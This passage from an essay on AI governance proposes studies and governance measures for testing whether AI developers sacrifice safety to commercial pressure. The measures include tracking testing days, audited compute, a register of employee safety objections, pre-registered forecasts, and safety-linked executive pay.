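Inspectors also need something definite to inspect, which is a harder problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, pointed out that companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore proposes building inspections around specific claims by the developer. The same approach would work for priorities. Instead of "we take safety seriously", which is impossible to check, a developer could claim "we did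 not shorten any planned test of this model to meet a release date", which an evaluator with access to the calendar could check.

Evaluators also depend on the companies for future access, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its own. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR deserves credit for these disclosures, but such conflicts will keep arising in a small field where inspectors and companies hire from the same pool.

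### Five studies

Researchers could test the question much more directly than anyone has so far. Some of the studies below need only public records, while others need a company's cooperation.

| Study | Unit | Measure | Comparison | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing time | A model release | Days of safety testing, and change from the planned release date | Before and after funding rounds, listings and rivals' launches | Companies choose when to raise money |
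| Safety laws | A company in each quarter | Precautions the law requires, and ones it doesn't | Covered and uncovered companies, before and after | Covered companies are larger and may act early |
| Computing power | A computing job | Chip-hours planned and delivered, by purpose | Safety research and capability research when chips run short | Mixed work that a company can label either way |
| Objections | A written safety objection | Whether the company made the requested change | Little and much revenue at stake | Objections differ in seriousness |
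| Predictions | A costly choice | Probability assigned in advance to each outcome | Forecasts from rival hypotheses | Companies may behave differently when watched |

A researcher could ask several outside testers how many days they had with each model, and check whether testing time falls around a stock market listing or a large funding round. METR knows this figure for each model it tested. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported METR's concern that it could not examine o3 as thoroughly as OpenAI's earlier o1.

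A company may raise money because it has a strong model almost ready. Rivals' launches are a better test because a company doesn't choose when they happen. Suppose Google plans to release a model on 1 June after 20 days of testing, and OpenAI launches a competitor on 10 May. An evaluator who had recorded Google's plan on 9 May could see whether Google moved the date and which tests it dropped. Without that record, a faster release might only mean that the tests went well.

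The small number of releases is also a problem. If testing time has a standard deviation of eight days across models, comparing 15 releases before an event with 15 after would reliably detect only a fall of about eight days or more. No single developer releases enough major models for a precise answer, so the study has to combine data from several developers. OpenAI expects to be ready to list its shares in 2027, so testing times need to be recorded from now on to provide a baseline.

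**Safety laws.** When a law such as SB 53 takes effect, a researcher can compare how covered companies and others change over the same period. If outside testing rose from 10 to 14 days at covered companies and from 8 to 9 at the others, the law's estimated effect would be three more days of testing.

The most interesting outcomes are precautions that the law doesn't require. SB 53, for example, sets no minimum testing time. If (b) is true and competition holds careful leaders back, a law that restrains their rivals should free them to do more than the minimum. If (c) is true, they should do only what the law requires and perhaps cut back on other precautions. SB 53 is a weak test because it barely slows anyone down. A compulsory waiting period of 60 or 90 days would be a much stronger test.

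Covered companies are bigger and closer to the frontier, so their testing might have increased even without the law. They may also change their practices as soon as a bill looks likely to pass, in which case a study that starts measuring on the day it becomes law would miss the effect. A year of earlier data would help with both problems. Comparing companies just above and just below the revenue threshold would also help, though there may be only two or three.

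**Computing power.** An audited record of chip-hours would replace companies' own figures for safety spending. The auditor could check a sample of jobs to see whether the company had labelled them correctly. If a company reports that 6% of its research computing went to safety, the auditor draws 400 of the jobs labelled as safety at random, weighted by chip-hours, and has engineers classify them without seeing the company's label. If they reclassify 100 as capability research, the estimated safety share falls to about 4.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.2% to 4.8%. The auditor would also have to sample the jobs labelled as capability research, in case some were safety work.

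We would learn much more from the record if it included plans. Companies set computing budgets in advance, but when a training run overruns or customer demand jumps, some teams have to give up chips. If capability teams usually got 95% of their promised hours in such weeks and safety teams got 70%, we would know which work the company protects. A large published budget could hide such a shortfall, much as OpenAI's promise of 20% did for the Superalignment team.

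### A register of safety objections

Of the five studies, the register of objections comes closest to observing the choice directly. A new entry is made whenever an employee asks in writing for a delay, an extra test or a restriction on safety grounds. It records what the employee asked for, how much revenue the company expected to lose by agreeing, who decided, and whether the company made the change before going ahead. An outside evaluator should keep the register so that managers can't quietly remove entries.

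Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Revenue at stake | Objections | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Much | 20 | 8 | 40% |

The gap is 50 percentage points, with a standard error of the square root of (0.9 × 0.1 / 20) + (0.4 × 0.6 / 20), or about 13 points. This gives a 95% interval of roughly 25 to 75 points. Chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap, but we would not know whether the true gap was moderate or very large.

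A gap of this size doesn't prove that the company puts money first. The objections to valuable products may have been weaker because more people had already checked those products. Independent experts could rate how serious each objection was without knowing the revenue at stake or the outcome, and researchers could then compare objections with similar ratings. If serious and well-supported objections still failed mostly when they were expensive, explanations other than money would become less plausible.

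The register could also help to separate hypotheses (b) and (c). If competition is the real constraint, expensive objections should fail mainly when a rival is close behind. If the company acts responsibly only where it pays, its lead over rivals should matter much less. Twenty expensive objections would be too few for this comparison, so it would need data from several companies or several years.

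The most serious bias comes from staff who stop objecting. Suppose employees at this company notice that expensive objections usually fail. The next year they have the same 20 concerns about valuable products, but raise only the ten they think they can win, and eight succeed. The success rate has doubled from 40% to 80%, and the gap has shrunk from 50 points to 10, even though the company hasn't changed any of its decisions. A company that frightened its staff into silence would look better on this measure than one that encouraged them to speak.

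Employees have some reason to be frightened. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers made up more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Employees can therefore face retaliation even when they report internally, but the figure doesn't show that most people who object suffer for it, since most whistleblowers probably start inside the company.

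Researchers can guard against the bias by tracking the number of objections per release as well as the success rate. A sudden fall in objections would be a warning, although it could also mean that the models had become safer. Better still, evaluators could pick releases at random and confidentially interview the people who worked on them about concerns they had kept to themselves. If the interviews revealed the ten missing concerns in the example, counting them as failures would give the true success rate of eight in 20.

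### Predictions made before the choice

After a company makes a decision, people can explain almost any choice with the theory they already favour. Someone who trusts Anthropic can attribute a release to confidence in its safeguards, and a delay can look like publicity to someone who distrusts it. Such explanations are much harder to sustain when people have registered their forecasts beforehand.

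The forecasters would choose a question with a date and a definite outcome, such as whether Anthropic will begin pretraining in January even if its evaluators say a listed security problem remains. They might also ask whether Google will release its next flagship model before publishing the safety report. People with different hypotheses would then each write down a probability.

Suppose those who think a company will accept real costs give a 70% chance that it delays in each of five cases, while those who think it won't give 20%. A delay multiplies the odds in favour of the first group by 3.5, and a decision not to delay multiplies them by 0.375. If the company delays three times out of five, an observer who started at even odds would end at about 6 to 1 for the first group. (This treats the five choices as independent, which is generous, because the same few executives would make all of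 them.)

A company that knows about the forecasts may behave well because it is being watched. That would be good for the public but would spoil the test, so forecasters could keep some questions sealed with a third party until after the decision. Forecasters also need to agree on the questions before anyone knows which choices will be awkward, or each side will pick the cases that suit it.

The companies could register predictions about themselves. An executive who says competition prevents a longer delay could state in advance how large a lead the company would need over its rivals to allow one. If the company later gained that lead and still didn't slow down, competition would no longer explain the decision by the executive's own standard.

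### Governance changes that would produce evidence

Companies could generate much of the missing evidence through ordinary governance. The simplest change would be to publish how often a board, trust or safety committee overruled management, and how often management overruled its own safety advisers. The number of cases reviewed matters as much as the number of vetoes. A committee that reviewed 40 releases and stopped none probably stops fewer than about 7% of the releases it reviews, while one that reviewed two and stopped neither might still stop most of them. Companies would reveal very little by publishing these counts a year late and without naming any model.

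Executive pay is a second source of evidence. In 2024 Microsoft said it would base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress in cybersecurity, and AI companies could do the same with safety. The board would then have to decide each year whether the results were good enough, and publish how much pay it had withheld. Paying full safety bonuses after a year of skipped tests would suggest that the company wasn't putting responsibility first.

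The choice of measure is critical, though. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, gave its executives safety bonuses for 2010, the year the rig exploded and killed 11 people, because its general accident statistics had improved. Paying executives for few reported incidents would also encourage them to report fewer. It would be better to reward things an auditor can verify, such as completing every planned test before release or telling victims promptly about a break-in.

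Bonuses would have little effect on the founders. For someone with nearly $20 billion in Anthropic shares, a $10 million bonus is about 0.05% of their stake. It could mean much more to the managers who set launch dates.

Reporting channels would produce better evidence if someone outside management received the reports. OpenAI has had an anonymous reporting line since April 2024, and its policy on raising concerns forbids retaliation. But the company's own legal, compliance, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations. OpenAI could send a copy of each safety concern to an embedded evaluator, who would add it to the register and publish the number of reports and how long they took to resolve. It could also let evaluators publish what several employees have separately told them, without asking OpenAI to confirm it first.

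Anthropic's trustees can replace most of the board, but they depend on the company's staff to explain the technical risks. A team of five engineers who worked only for the trust might cost $10 million a year, which Anthropic took in about every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Before each major release, these engineers could write down their own estimate of the danger before seeing the company's. OpenAI's safety committee could hire a similar team. After a few years, researchers could compare the two sets of estimates. If a company's estimates were lower than the engineers' mainly for its most profitable models, commercial pressure had probably influenced its judgement, even if everyone involved believed their own numbers.
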